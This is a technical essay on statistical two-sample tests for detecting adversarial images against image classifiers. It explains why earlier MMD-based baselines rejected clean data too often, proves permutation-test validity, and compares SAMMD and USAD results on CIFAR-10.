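Gao and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and concluded from the results that adversarial images can depend on one another. HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if independent. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

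How much this matters depends on the attacker. If the original images are independent and the attacker alters each one separately by the same rule, the altered images are also independent, given the network. Using the same network for every attack therefore doesn't create dependence by itself, and any dependence must come from another source, such as the attacker's choice of photographs. The measurements are about adversarial images, so they can't explain why a test would reject clean ones.

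As a remedy they replaced the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, a method that statisticians use for time series and other dependent data. It pairs the $i$-th reference image $x_i$ with the $i$-th query image $y_i$ and computes, for every two pairs,

$$h_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j) + k(y_i,y_j) - k(x_i,y_j) - k(y_i,x_j).$$

The average of $h_{ij}$ over all $i \ne j$ estimates $\mathrm{MMD}^2$. To find a threshold, the wild bootstrap leaves the images where they are and multiplies each $h_{ij}$ by a product of random weights, $W_iW_j$, before averaging. Repeating this with new weights gives a set of values to compare with the original average.

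When each weight $W_i$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss, the wild bootstrap is a permutation test that swaps images only within pairs. This is because exchanging $x_i$ and $y_i$ flips the sign of every $h_{ij}$ with $j \ne i$, exactly as setting $W_i = -1$ does. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* that an MMD test with a fixed kernel controls its type I error even in small samples, whether it uses permutations or a wild bootstrap.

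Gao and colleagues used weights that vary continuously and can be correlated:

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\eta_t,$$

where each $\eta_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Each weight has a correlation of $e^{-1/l}$ with the one before it. With $l = 20$ that correlation is 0.95, so images near one another in the list get similar weights, and the resampled values reflect any dependence between them. For a time series, this makes obvious sense. A batch of images has no natural order, so the method helps only if the images that depend on one another also happen to be close together in the list.

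### The tests on LID and Mahalanobis features

Gao and colleagues used two baselines. MMD-LID replaces each image with its LID features and applies the MMD with a Gaussian kernel to these features. MMD-M does the same with Mahalanobis features.

The paper's brief description of the two tests doesn't specify which images supplied the neighbours for LID, whether the reference and query images came from the same pool, whether the Mahalanobis features included the pre-processing step, or how the thresholds were set. All of these could affect the type I error.

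The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. Gao and colleagues did 20 rounds, and in each round they ran every test on 100 random subsets of 500 images each, at a significance level of 0.05. To measure the type I error, they compared clean images with other clean images and counted the rejections.

That design is precise enough to expose a bad test. It gives 2,000 decisions per test, and if they were independent, the standard error on a true rate of 5% would be about half a percentage point. They aren't quite independent, because a round of 100 comparisons between two sets of 500 needs 100,000 images and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000, so many images must appear more than once. Anything that a test fits once per round also affects all 100 decisions in that round. But even if each round counted as one observation, the standard error would be about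 5 points, and a measured rate of 20% would be three standard errors above 5%.

Gao and colleagues report that both tests had a type I error "much higher" than 0.05. They plot the rates but don't state them in the text, and the size of the error matters. If a test rejects 15% of clean batches, its threshold is somewhat too low, and an operator might accept that. A test that rejects nearly all of them can distinguish the reference set from the query batch even when nobody has altered either, which would suggest a systematic difference in how the experiment treated the two.

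The researchers blame the features' sensitivity in a single sentence and report no separate experiment to support this explanation. They also decided not to measure the tests' power against attacks, because the tests rejected clean data more often than their significance level allowed.

Leaving out the power was reasonable, since a high figure would have been misleading next to SAMMD's. But each threshold could have been raised until the test rejected only 5% of clean batches, and the power measured at that threshold. This would have separated two possibilities that the published result does not distinguish. If the power had stayed high, LID and Mahalanobis features would be useful for two-sample tests, and only the thresholds would be wrong. If it had fallen to around 5%, the tests would have been reacting to something other than attacks.

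The finding also rests on a single dataset. Gao and colleagues report results for SAMMD and other tests on two other datasets, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, but they don't include MMD-LID or MMD-M in those comparisons.

### How SAMMD got its own error rate

SAMMD did much better on clean data, partly because Gao and colleagues used clean data to choose the parameter $l$ of the wild bootstrap. They picked $l = 0.2$, the value that brought SAMMD's type I error closest to 0.05.

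Calibrating a test on clean data is legitimate, but it changes what the reported error rate means. If you try several settings and keep the one whose error rate is closest to 5%, a rate near 5% is a result of that choice. Checking the error rate properly requires clean images that weren't used to choose the setting. Gao and colleagues don't describe a similar calibration for MMD-LID or MMD-M, so the comparison may have favoured SAMMD.

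How much it favoured SAMMD depends on the effect of the chosen value, $l = 0.2$. At this value, neighbouring weights in the wild bootstrap have a correlation of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and weights two places apart have a correlation of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The weights are practically independent, so the wild bootstrap makes almost no allowance for dependence.

The calibration probably didn't give SAMMD much of an advantage, because it ended up with roughly what a standard method for independent data would have used. If the two baselines got their thresholds from an ordinary permutation test, tuning alone is unlikely to explain why they did so much worse.

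This setting also weakens part of the paper's argument. The wild bootstrap was supposed to deal with dependent adversarial images, but it can hardly do so here because its weights are nearly independent. If dependence had been a serious problem in these batches, the bootstrap would not have fixed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a better kernel helps the MMD detect attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the third reason for the earlier failure.

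### What the experiment leaves open

The public code doesn't fill in the missing details about the two baselines, MMD-LID and MMD-M. The guide that Gao and colleagues published with it lists seven tests for comparison with SAMMD, but neither baseline is among them. Three of the seven are versions of the MMD with different kernels, two compare the sets at a small number of optimised points or frequencies, and two train a classifier to tell the sets apart. The guide also comes with trained models and ready-made adversarial images, which would help someone check SAMMD, but anyone checking the two baselines would have to guess how to build them.

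Independent replications of the two error rates are hard to find. Zhou and colleagues have since run SAMMD, but a result for SAMMD is not evidence about tests on other features.

Even a successful replication wouldn't show why MMD-LID rejected clean data. MMD-LID differs from an ordinary MMD test on pixels in several ways: it uses a network's activations, reduces them to a few scores, and uses other images to compute those scores. Testing whether sensitivity is the cause would require varying it while keeping the rest fixed. For example, one could compute the Mahalanobis score from different layers, measure how strongly each version responds to faint noise, and check whether tests using the more responsive versions reject more clean batches. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

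The closest thing to one is the contrast between the two baselines themselves, and it doesn't favour their explanation. On CIFAR-10, faint random noise barely moves LID scores, whereas Mahalanobis scores respond strongly even to mild noise. If sensitivity to any perturbation were behind the false alarms, MMD-M should have a serious problem and MMD-LID a much smaller one. Both had error rates far above 0.05. (This is only suggestive, since the earlier experiments used different networks and MMD-LID might have had some problem of its own.)

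These error rates also do not carry over to the original single-input detectors. Suppose some quirk of an experiment shifts a feature of the clean query images upwards by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the feature follows a normal distribution. A single-input detector set to flag the highest 5% of clean images will then flag about 6%, an increase hardly anyone would notice. But a simple two-sample test that compares the averages of 500 query images and 500 reference images, also at the 5% level, will reject about 35% of the time.

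## Why sensitivity alone cannot raise the type I error, and what can

A permutation test keeps its type I error at or below its significance level for any fixed feature, even one that changes completely when a single pixel changes. The proof helps diagnose a test that rejects too much clean data, because an experiment can violate each of the proof's assumptions.

### Why the feature doesn't matter

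Suppose six clean images have scores of 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 30. Three are the reference set and three are the query batch, and the test statistic is the average query score minus the average reference score. There are 20 ways to choose the three queries, and the statistic is largest, at 12, when the queries score 19, 24 and 30. If all six images came from the same source, the 20 splits are equally likely, so a test that rejects only for this split has a type I error of exactly 1/20, or 5%.

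A far more sensitive feature might change the scores to 3, 900, 41, 7,000, 12 and 260, and a different split might come top. But there are still 20 splits, and barring ties, the real one still has a 1/20 probability of coming top.

(The MMD needs more than six images. When the two sets are the same size, exchanging them leaves the MMD unchanged, so every value appears twice among the 20 splits. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/20, and a test at the 5% level can never reject.)

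*Exact testing with random permutations* gives two versions of the general proof, which works the same way. The proof assumes that we fix the feature and the statistic before looking at the data, and that the null hypothesis is true.

1. All $n+m$ images are independent draws from one distribution. So if you know which images are in the pool, but not the order in which they arrived, every order is equally likely.
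2. Compute the statistic for every possible order, treating the first $n$ images as the reference set and the other $m$ as the query batch. This gives a list of $(n+m)!$ values.
3. The list depends only on which images are in the pool. If someone had shuffled the pool beforehand, you would get the same values in a different sequence.
4. Mark an order if no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the values on the list are at least as high as its own. At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the orders can get a mark.
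5. The test rejects when the real order has a mark. Since the real order is equally likely to be any of them, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

The argument holds for every possible pool, so it also holds on average over pools, and the type I error is at most $\alpha$. The feature is used only at step 2, where it determines the values on the list. A sensitive feature may spread those values out, but it can't put more than 5% of them in the top 5%.

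Nobody computes the whole list, since there are about $2.7 \times 10^{299}$ ways to split 1,000 images into two sets of 500. With $R$ random reshuffles, the real value and the reshuffled ones are $R+1$ random picks from the same list, so the real value is equally likely to have any rank among them. The type I error is then at most

$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha(R+1) \rfloor}{R+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. For 199 reshuffles and a level of 5%, that is 10/200. Zhou and colleagues restate the proof for the statistics in their own test, and point out that ties only make rejection less likely.

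Step 3 implicitly requires the allowed reshuffles to form a group in the mathematical sense, meaning that undoing one, or doing two in a row, gives another allowed reshuffle. The set of all reshuffles has this property. Some researchers have used only "balanced" reshuffles, in which half of each pretend set comes from the real reference set and half from the real query batch. These don't form a group, and *Exact testing with random permutations* warns that tests based on them can reject too often.

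### What sensitivity does change

Sensitivity affects a test's power, but a more sensitive feature does not always give more power. A cryptographic hash, for example, is an extremely sensitive feature. It turns an image file into a number that looks random and changes completely if any pixel does. A permutation test on hashes is valid, since the hashes of clean reference images and clean query images are equally random. It is also useless, with a power of about 5%, because the hashes of adversarial images look just as random. Sensitivity helps only if the attack moves the feature in a consistent way, as when it raises most of the Mahalanobis distances in a batch.

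Sensitivity can also make an existing problem worse. Suppose an experiment treats clean query images slightly differently from reference images, for instance by saving them in another file format. The test will reject if its feature is sensitive to that difference, whereas the mistake would go unnoticed with a less sensitive feature. Gao and colleagues may therefore be partly right about sensitivity, but it has this effect only when there is some difference between the two sets of images for the feature to detect.

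LID and Mahalanobis features can easily introduce such a difference, because both depend on other images. The proof still holds in some cases. If the other images come from outside the test, one can treat everything computed from them as a constant. If they are the whole pool, reference and query together, reshuffling doesn't change them. If the test recomputes the features after every reshuffle, using the images newly assigned to the reference set, the fitting is part of the statistic. The proof fails when a program computes the features once, using the real reference set, and then shuffles the finished scores.

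### Parameters fitted on the reference set

Estimating the means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score from the reference set makes them fit the reference images better than they fit any others.

One can work out the size of this effect exactly for Gaussian data. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and estimate their mean and their covariance, dividing by $n-1$ as usual. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the fitted points is always

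$$\frac{d(n-1)}{n},$$

whatever the points are. For fresh points from the same distribution, the expected value is

$$d\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}.$$

With 500 points in 100 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 99.8 for the fitted points and about 125.6 for fresh ones. The 500 points happen to spread too little in some directions, which makes the estimated covariance too small there. Its inverse then exaggerates the distance of any new point that lies further out in those directions.

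If a two-sample test computes these distances once and then shuffles them between two sets of 500, the difference between the shuffled sets' averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The real difference of 25.8 is nearly 20 times as large, so the test will reject practically every clean batch. A single-input detector that flagged any distance in the top 5% for the fitted points would flag more than half of the fresh points.

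The gap shrinks as the number of fitted points grows, but it can matter even when that number is large. Suppose the class averages and shared covariance of 512 activations are estimated from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and each class follows the ideal Gaussian model. The squared distance from an image to its own class average then has a mean of 512 for training images and about 517.5 for fresh ones. Its standard deviation across images is 32, so the difference is not noticeable in single scores. But if the reference set contains 500 of these training images and the query batch contains 500 fresh ones, a simple test comparing their average scores at the 5% level will reject about 78% of the time.

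The easiest repair is to fit the parameters on a third set of clean images that shares no images with the reference set or the query batch. This can be the training set, as long as the reference and query images come from elsewhere. The fit may still be poor, but it will be equally poor for the reference and query images. Zhou and colleagues take this approach with the weights that combine the two statistics in their own test. They estimate the weights from clean images beforehand and keep them fixed during the reshuffling, and their proof requires the weights to be independent of the images under test.

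If there are no images to spare, the test can refit the parameters after each reshuffle. The parameters then fit each reshuffled reference set too closely, just as they did the real one, so the gap of about 26 also appears in the reshuffled values and the threshold rises to match. This takes more computation, and the higher threshold will probably cause the test to miss some weak attacks.

### Neighbours taken from the reference set

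LID estimates have a similar problem if the neighbours come from the reference set. The worst mistake is to let a reference image count as its own neighbour. Its smallest distance is then zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so its LID estimate is 0. Query images still get ordinary positive estimates, so the test rejects every time, on clean and adversarial data alike. Adding a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero prevents a crash, but reference images still get much lower estimates than queries.

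A less obvious mistake can come from trying to prevent this. A program can sort the distances from each image and drop the smallest, assuming it is the image's distance to itself. This is correct for a reference image, but for a query image it discards the real nearest neighbour. If neighbours follow the $r^m$ pattern and the estimate uses 20 of them, this raises the query's LID by about 16% on average. A single estimate from 20 neighbours already has an error of more than 20%, so each score would look reasonable on its own, but a test comparing 500 scores with 500 others would almost certainly reject.

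Even a program that handles self-matches correctly treats the two sets differently. With a reference set of 100, a reference image's neighbours come from the other 99 images, while a query image's neighbours come from all 100. This probably matters little, since LID depends on the ratios between distances and not on how crowded the data is.

Scoring the reference images against one minibatch and the query images against another could do more harm, because any peculiarity of either minibatch shifts all the scores computed against it. Shuffling the finished scores mixes the shifted scores across both groups, so the threshold does not account for the shift.

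All of these problems disappear if the neighbours of every image under test, reference or query, come from one separate collection of clean images. For a given collection, the LID estimate is then a fixed function of the image, and the proof applies unchanged. Searching the whole pool for neighbours, leaving out only the image itself, is also valid. This needs no extra images, but images in an adversarial query batch can then be one another's neighbours, which might make the attack harder to detect.

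### A classifier trained on the reference images

Both features are computed from a network's activations, which depend on weights fitted to the training images. The network usually classifies those images more accurately and more confidently than new images from the same source, so the training images' activations tend to be closer to the class averages.

If the reference set consists of training images and the query batch doesn't, their activations have different distributions even though the images themselves come from the same one. This can happen even with a separate collection of neighbours and separately fitted covariances, because the network's weights depend on the training images. The difference should be larger for a network that has nearly memorised its training images than for one whose accuracy is about the same on training and new images.

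The repair is to take the reference set from images that the network has never seen. CIFAR-10 comes with 10,000 test images for this sort of purpose. To measure the type I error, Zhou and colleagues divided those images into two halves and drew the reference images from one half and the queries from the other. A company monitoring a deployed classifier would likewise need to keep back some clean images when training it. (Drawing both sets at random from the training images would also give a valid test, but it wouldn't show how the detector behaves on new images.)

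The type I error guarantee fails here even though the permutation procedure is correct. Shuffling the images is justified only if they are interchangeable in the features the network computes as well as in how they look to a person.

### A kernel tuned on the images under test

Tuning a kernel on the images under test exaggerates chance differences between them, which can greatly raise the type I error. Suppose a researcher tries ten kernels whose results are independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reports the one with the strongest result. The probability that none of them flags a clean batch is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the type I error is about 40%. In practice the kernels' results will be correlated, and the type I error will be lower.

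Combining kernels allows even more freedom. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, analyse a test that takes the best weighted combination of $d$ statistics, such as MMD estimates from $d$ different kernels. They show that on clean data the best combination, measured in standard deviations, follows a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. Someone who forgot about the tuning would treat it as a single normal statistic and reject above 1.645. That would reject 26% of clean batches with two statistics and about 99% with ten.

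Kübler and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let $A_i$ be the event that the tuning picks test $i$, with statistic $\tau_i$ and threshold $t_i$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{reject} \mid H_0) = \sum_i \Pr(\tau_i > t_i \mid A_i, H_0)\,\Pr(A_i \mid H_0).$$

An ordinary threshold $t_i$ keeps $\Pr(\tau_i > t_i \mid H_0)$ below 5%. But test $i$ tends to be selected when its statistic $\tau_i$ happens to be high, so $\Pr(\tau_i > t_i \mid A_i, H_0)$, where $A_i$ is the event that test $i$ is selected, can be much larger.

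Splitting the data removes this link. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which divides each set of images into a training part and a testing part, chooses the kernel that appears most powerful on the training parts, then runs a permutation test with that kernel on the testing parts. The testing parts had no influence on the choice, so for them the kernel is a fixed feature and the proof applies. According to the paper, without the split the test rejects a true null hypothesis "far too often".

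Splitting the data matters most for kernels with many adjustable parameters. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) builds its kernel with a deep network because a Gaussian kernel treats the data uniformly and can need many samples to distinguish complicated distributions. Such a network could separate almost any two sets of images if it were trained on the same images it was tested on.

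Splitting leaves fewer images for the test itself, which lowers its power. If the training part is too small, the kernel also fits chance features of those few images. Kübler and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the proportions. Their alternative uses all the data for both purposes and corrects the threshold. When one kernel is selected over the others, its statistic must be above a certain value, so its distribution on clean data is a normal curve with the lower part cut off, and the corrected threshold is computed from this truncated curve. They extended the idea to weighted combinations of kernels, and in their experiments the resulting test had more power than splitting did at any proportion. However, it needs statistics that are jointly normal, such as a simplified MMD estimate that uses each image in only one comparison.

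One can also repeat the whole tuning procedure after every reshuffle. This is valid for the same reason that refitting the covariance is, but a test with 199 reshuffles then requires tuning the kernel 200 times. Kübler and colleagues consider this too much computation for real applications.

Some data-dependent choices don't need such treatment. For example, a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth is often set to the median distance between images in the pool. This median doesn't depend on which images are labelled as queries, so it's the same for every reshuffle and the test stays valid.

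### Duplicates and dependent images

The first step of the proof assumes that the images are independent draws, but real-world clean data often isn't independent. Someone might upload a burst of near-identical photographs, or a camera might send successive frames of a video.

Suppose the reference set has 500 unrelated images and the query batch has ten almost identical frames from each of 50 scenes. The average score of the query batch then varies about as much as an average over 50 images. Reshuffling spreads each scene's frames across both sets, so the reshuffled differences in averages are too small to reflect this variability. A test that compares the averages at a stated level of 5% will therefore reject about 40% of the time, even if the scenes come from the same source as the reference images.

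The simplest repair is to keep one frame from each scene. If that wastes too much data, the defender can build the reference set from similar groups of ten frames and reshuffle whole groups. The wild bootstrap that Gao and colleagues used is another option for data with a natural order, such as a video stream.

Photographs that appear in both sets usually reduce the MMD and make false alarms rarer, but LID is an exception. If the collection searched for neighbours contains copies of some query images, those queries have a neighbour at distance zero and their LID estimates collapse toward zero. The collection should therefore contain no copies of the images being tested.

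Experimenters can pool all the clean images and randomly split them into a reference set and a query batch. Every split is then equally likely, so steps 2 to 5 of the proof hold even if the pool is full of duplicates. Defenders usually can't do this, because their queries arrive from outside. A test may therefore have a type I error of 5% in an experiment with randomly split images but raise many more false alarms on real traffic.

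### A miscounted p-value

The correct p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$, where $m$ is now the number of reshuffles and $b$ is the number that give a value at least as large as the real one. Many programs compute $b/m$ instead, which looks more natural because it is an unbiased estimate of the p-value one would get from all possible reshuffles.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, work out what this does to the type I error. On clean data without ties, $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$. The test rejects when $b \le m\alpha$, which gives

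$$\Pr(\text{reject} \mid H_0) = \frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}.$$

With the wrong formula, 100 reshuffles and a level of 5%, the test rejects when $b$ is at most 5, so its type I error is 6/101, or 5.9%. With the correct formula, the test no longer rejects when $b$ is 5, since $(5+1)/101$ is above 0.05, and the type I error is 5/101, or just under 5%. With 1,000 reshuffles, the wrong formula gives 51/1,001, or 5.1%.

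An error of that size hardly matters for a single test at the 5% level, but it matters a lot for a monitor that runs constantly. Suppose the operator tests 30,000 clean batches a month and will accept one false alarm per 10,000 batches, or three a month. With 1,000 reshuffles, the wrong formula gives a p-value of zero whenever no reshuffled value reaches the real one. This happens about once in 1,000 clean batches, so the operator will get about 30 false alarms a month. Phipson and Smyth give the same arithmetic for 30,000 genes, and note that no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero.

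The p-value can be fixed by simply adding 1 to its numerator and denominator. With 1,000 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/1,001, so a test at a level of 1 in 10,000 will never reject. The operator needs at least 9,999 reshuffles to test at that level.

### Which causes could explain the 2021 result

Without code for MMD-LID and MMD-M, we can only infer why they rejected so much clean data. But SAMMD's type I error stayed close to 5%, which narrows the possibilities. The table shows which tests each mistake could affect.

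| Possible mistake | MMD-LID | MMD-M | SAMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages and covariance fitted on the reference images | No | Yes | No |
| Neighbours taken from the reference set | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier trained on the reference images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel tuned on the images under test | Yes | Yes | No, as it used separate images |
| Dependent images in the query batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
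| Real value left out of the p-value | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly |

Miscounting the p-value can't be the main explanation for the raised type I error. The SAMMD algorithm in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* leaves the statistic from the unshuffled data out of the count, and the two baselines may well have used the same rule. But with 100 reshuffles, this would raise the type I error from 5% to only about 6%, and it would do the same to all three tests.

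Dependence is also an unlikely cause, because the experiment used random subsets of clean images, which protects against it if both sets came from the same pool. Kernel tuning is harder to rule out, since the baselines might not have had the separate tuning images that SAMMD had. But the baselines used a Gaussian kernel, and adjusting its bandwidth leaves much less room for overfitting than training a deep network.

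A reference set of training images would be a more serious problem, but it should have affected SAMMD too, because SAMMD uses the classifier's penultimate-layer activations. SAMMD might have been largely unaffected if its kernel responds only weakly to the difference between training images and new ones. In that case, sensitivity would contribute to the type I error, because all three tests would have the same flawed reference set and those with more sensitive features would flag clean data more often.

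The remaining candidates, the class averages, the covariance and the neighbours, fit the pattern best because SAMMD uses none of them. They would require a separate flaw in each baseline, but using the reference set as the source of clean images for both features could have caused both flaws. If the Mahalanobis fit covered all 512 activations of ResNet-18's penultimate layer, it must have used more than the 500 reference images, because the covariance matrix of 500 points in 512 dimensions isn't invertible. A larger clean set would still cause false rejections if it included the reference images. With 5,000 images, the ideal Gaussian model predicts a gap of about 61 between fitted and fresh images, more than enough for the test to reject every time.

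The thresholds also may not have come from a permutation test. If the baselines used SAMMD's wild bootstrap, which has normally distributed weights, the 5% guarantee is only approximate. With 500 images on each side and nearly independent weights, the approximation should be good, so the bootstrap probably wouldn't produce large errors either.

Researchers could settle most of this with a fairly small experiment. They would compute both features with neighbours, class averages and covariances from a separate set of clean images, randomly split the remaining unseen images into reference sets and query batches, and run an ordinary permutation test with a fixed kernel. If the sensitivity explanation is right, the tests should still reject far too much clean data, since the features are as sensitive as before. According to the proof, the type I error should be at most 5%.

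## Later experiments with sensitive statistics and with shifted clean data

Gao and colleagues never varied sensitivity to perturbations on its own, so their experiment can't show whether that sensitivity causes false alarms. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues built a test around it, called USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection). USAD combines two statistics, one of which measures how strongly the classifier reacts to noise added to each image. If sensitivity to perturbations made a test invalid, USAD should reject far too much clean data.

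### How USAD measures spread and instability

Both statistics use the classifier's penultimate-layer activations, as SAMMD does. The variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the activations are in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel $k$, the spread of a distribution $P$ is

$$V_P = 1 - E[k(f(x), f(x'))],$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations of image $x$, and $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$. In words, it is one minus the average similarity of two random images. VD is the squared difference, $(V_P - V_Q)^2$. If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.30 and two query images have 0.45, the spreads are 0.70 and 0.55, and VD is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Squaring means that the test can reject a batch for being too tightly clustered as well as for being too scattered.

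The second statistic is the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD). Its starting point is that adversarial examples tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where a little noise can change the activations a lot. The computation goes like this:

1. Make 200 copies of an image and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 1/255 per colour value.
2. Run the copies through the classifier and record their activations.
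3. Compute the covariance matrix of those activations, which describes how far and in which directions the noise moved them.
4. Do this for every reference and query image, then compute the MMD between the two collections of matrices.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation that each statistic responds to what it is meant to measure. They used a two-dimensional classifier with a straight boundary. When they moved the query points towards the boundary, from a distance of 0.50 to 0.02, the average PCD rose from 0.0000 to 1.6369, while VD stayed at about 0.003. When they scattered the points more widely at a fixed distance from the boundary, VD rose from 0.0035 to 0.2178 and PCD stayed at zero.

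USAD puts VD and PCD in a vector $T$ and computes $T^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} T$. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how much VD and PCD vary, and vary together, when both sets are clean. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

The validity proof requires $\hat\Sigma$ to be independent of the images under test. It's not entirely clear that the experiments met this condition, because the same symbol is used for the reference set and for the pool of clean images from which the batches for estimating $\hat\Sigma$ were drawn. Any harm would probably be small, because $\hat\Sigma$ is a symmetric two-by-two matrix with three distinct entries, and multiplying them all by a constant doesn't affect the decision, so there is little to overfit. The covariance matrix of 512 activations, by comparison, has 131,328 distinct entries.

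### Rejection rates with and without an attack

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier at the 5% level. Each value is an average over 1,000 repetitions. The attack is PGD with a budget of 4/255. The last three tests combine MMDs with different kernels.

| Test | Clean batches rejected (50 images) | Power (10 adversarial images) |
|---|---|---|
| VD | 0.060 | 1.000 |
| PCD | 0.056 | 0.486 |
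| USAD | 0.038 | 1.000 |
| SAMMD | 0.040 | 0.292 |
| MMDAgg | 0.050 | 0.342 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.030 | 0.524 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.040 | 0.752 |

If the repetitions were independent, the standard error on a true rate of 5% would be about 0.7 percentage points. VD's 6.0% would be about 1.5 standard errors above 5%, which is not unusual, and PCD's 5.6% is closer to 5%.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the type I error for several batch sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), and all the tests stayed close to 5%. With batches of 10 and a reference set of 100, PCD rejected 6.1%, 5.0% and 5.4% of clean batches when it used 50, 100 and 200 noisy copies per image. An experiment on diluted attacks provided an accidental check, because one setting called for 1% adversarial images in a batch of 50, which rounds down to none. USAD rejected 4.4% of these entirely clean batches.

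Their video experiment is less informative. They compared clips of 40 frames and reported a type I error of 0.0%, with 81.5% of attacks detected. Frames from one video aren't independent, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply here. Two different videos would normally be easy to tell apart, so the paired clean clips presumably came from the same video and may have shared frames, which would make false alarms artificially rare.

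The results for PCD are the most relevant to the 2021 explanation. PCD measures how a classifier reacts to faint noise, and its power on 10 images was well above SAMMD's, yet it rejected clean batches at close to the stated rate. This refutes the general claim that a test built on a perturbation-sensitive statistic must reject too much clean data. It also shows that the permutation proof's assumptions can hold in an ordinary CIFAR-10 experiment with the same kind of classifier that Gao and colleagues used.

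It doesn't show what went wrong with MMD-LID and MMD-M, because Zhou and colleagues didn't run either. They left LID and other single-input detectors out of their main comparison because such detectors don't explicitly control the type I error. Also, a high PCD means that the two sets react differently to noise, whereas Gao and colleagues were concerned about features whose values change whenever someone perturbs the image. A defender of their explanation could say that only the second kind of sensitivity is harmful, but would then need to explain why the proof fails for that kind.

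### Where the extra power comes from

USAD does not need the added noise to get a perfect score on 10 images, since VD alone gets the same score. PCD becomes useful when the attacker knows about the detector. Zhou and colleagues changed the PGD attack so that it also optimized for a small test statistic. On batches of 10, this cut VD's power from 1.000 to 0.186 and PCD's from 0.486 to 0.388. The attack was less effective against the combined statistic, with USAD keeping a power of 0.818 on 10 images and 0.998 on 20. USAD rejected only 44.8% of batches of 50 under an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which changed the images very slightly.

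Combining statistics can lower power. When only 20% of the images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, VD alone had a power of 0.778, but combining it with PCD in USAD lowered the power to 0.350, because PCD added almost no signal (its own power was 0.066). Adding the MMD as a third statistic lowered the power against the weakest attack from 0.769 to 0.611. A useless extra statistic dilutes the signal but doesn't affect validity, because the permutation test adjusts the threshold to match.

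Some statistics, by contrast, barely respond to attacks. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran a public benchmark for detecting changes in data, with 1,000 images per sample. On CIFAR-10, two versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distributions of individual values, detected none of the adversarial shifts, and an MMD test detected 7%. The paper attributes these low rates to the way attacks target the boundary between classes and leave the distribution of each pixel value nearly unchanged.

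Each of those percentages comes from only 15 comparisons, so 7% is a single detection, and a test with a true power of 15% would still detect nothing in about one of every eleven such sets. But the results are consistent with the earlier failures of the MMD on raw pixels. Choosing a less sensitive statistic to avoid false alarms would therefore reduce power unnecessarily, since a correct threshold already solves that problem.

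### Two ways to flag clean data

So far "clean" has meant unattacked images from the same source as the reference set. An operator who complains that a detector "flags clean data" may instead mean unattacked images from a different distribution. Suppose a company builds its reference set in summer, and by December its customers are sending photographs of snow. Nobody has attacked these images, but the query distribution has changed, so the null hypothesis is false and a test that rejects it is right.

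| Query batch | Null hypothesis | What a rejection is |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images from the reference distribution | True | A type I error |
| Clean images from a different distribution | False | A correct but unwanted detection |
| A batch with adversarial images | False | A correct and wanted detection |

The two kinds of false alarm depend differently on batch size. In the first row, a valid test rejects at most 5% of batches, however many images each batch contains. In the second row there is no such limit, and a larger batch makes a rejection more likely. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that real data never follows a model exactly, so a test of strict equality will always reject with enough data. Lowering the level from 5% to 1% only increases the amount of data needed.

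Sensitivity can't raise the type I error, but it can make a test better at detecting a benign shift (a change in clean data that no attacker caused). The explanation by Gao and colleagues would make sense, at least for the Mahalanobis score, if the complaint about LID and Mahalanobis features were that they react to new cameras or JPEG compression. But Gao and colleagues meant their experiment to measure the type I error, with clean CIFAR-10 images in both samples, so there should have been no shift to detect.

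### How USAD's statistics respond to a benign shift

Zhou and colleagues tested the second row of the table with CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to match the CIFAR-10 test images as closely as possible. They compared each of 30 reference sets of 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 100 batches of 50 CIFAR-10.1 images. PCD rejected 7.77% of these clean batches and VD rejected 9.75%. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for the combined USAD test.

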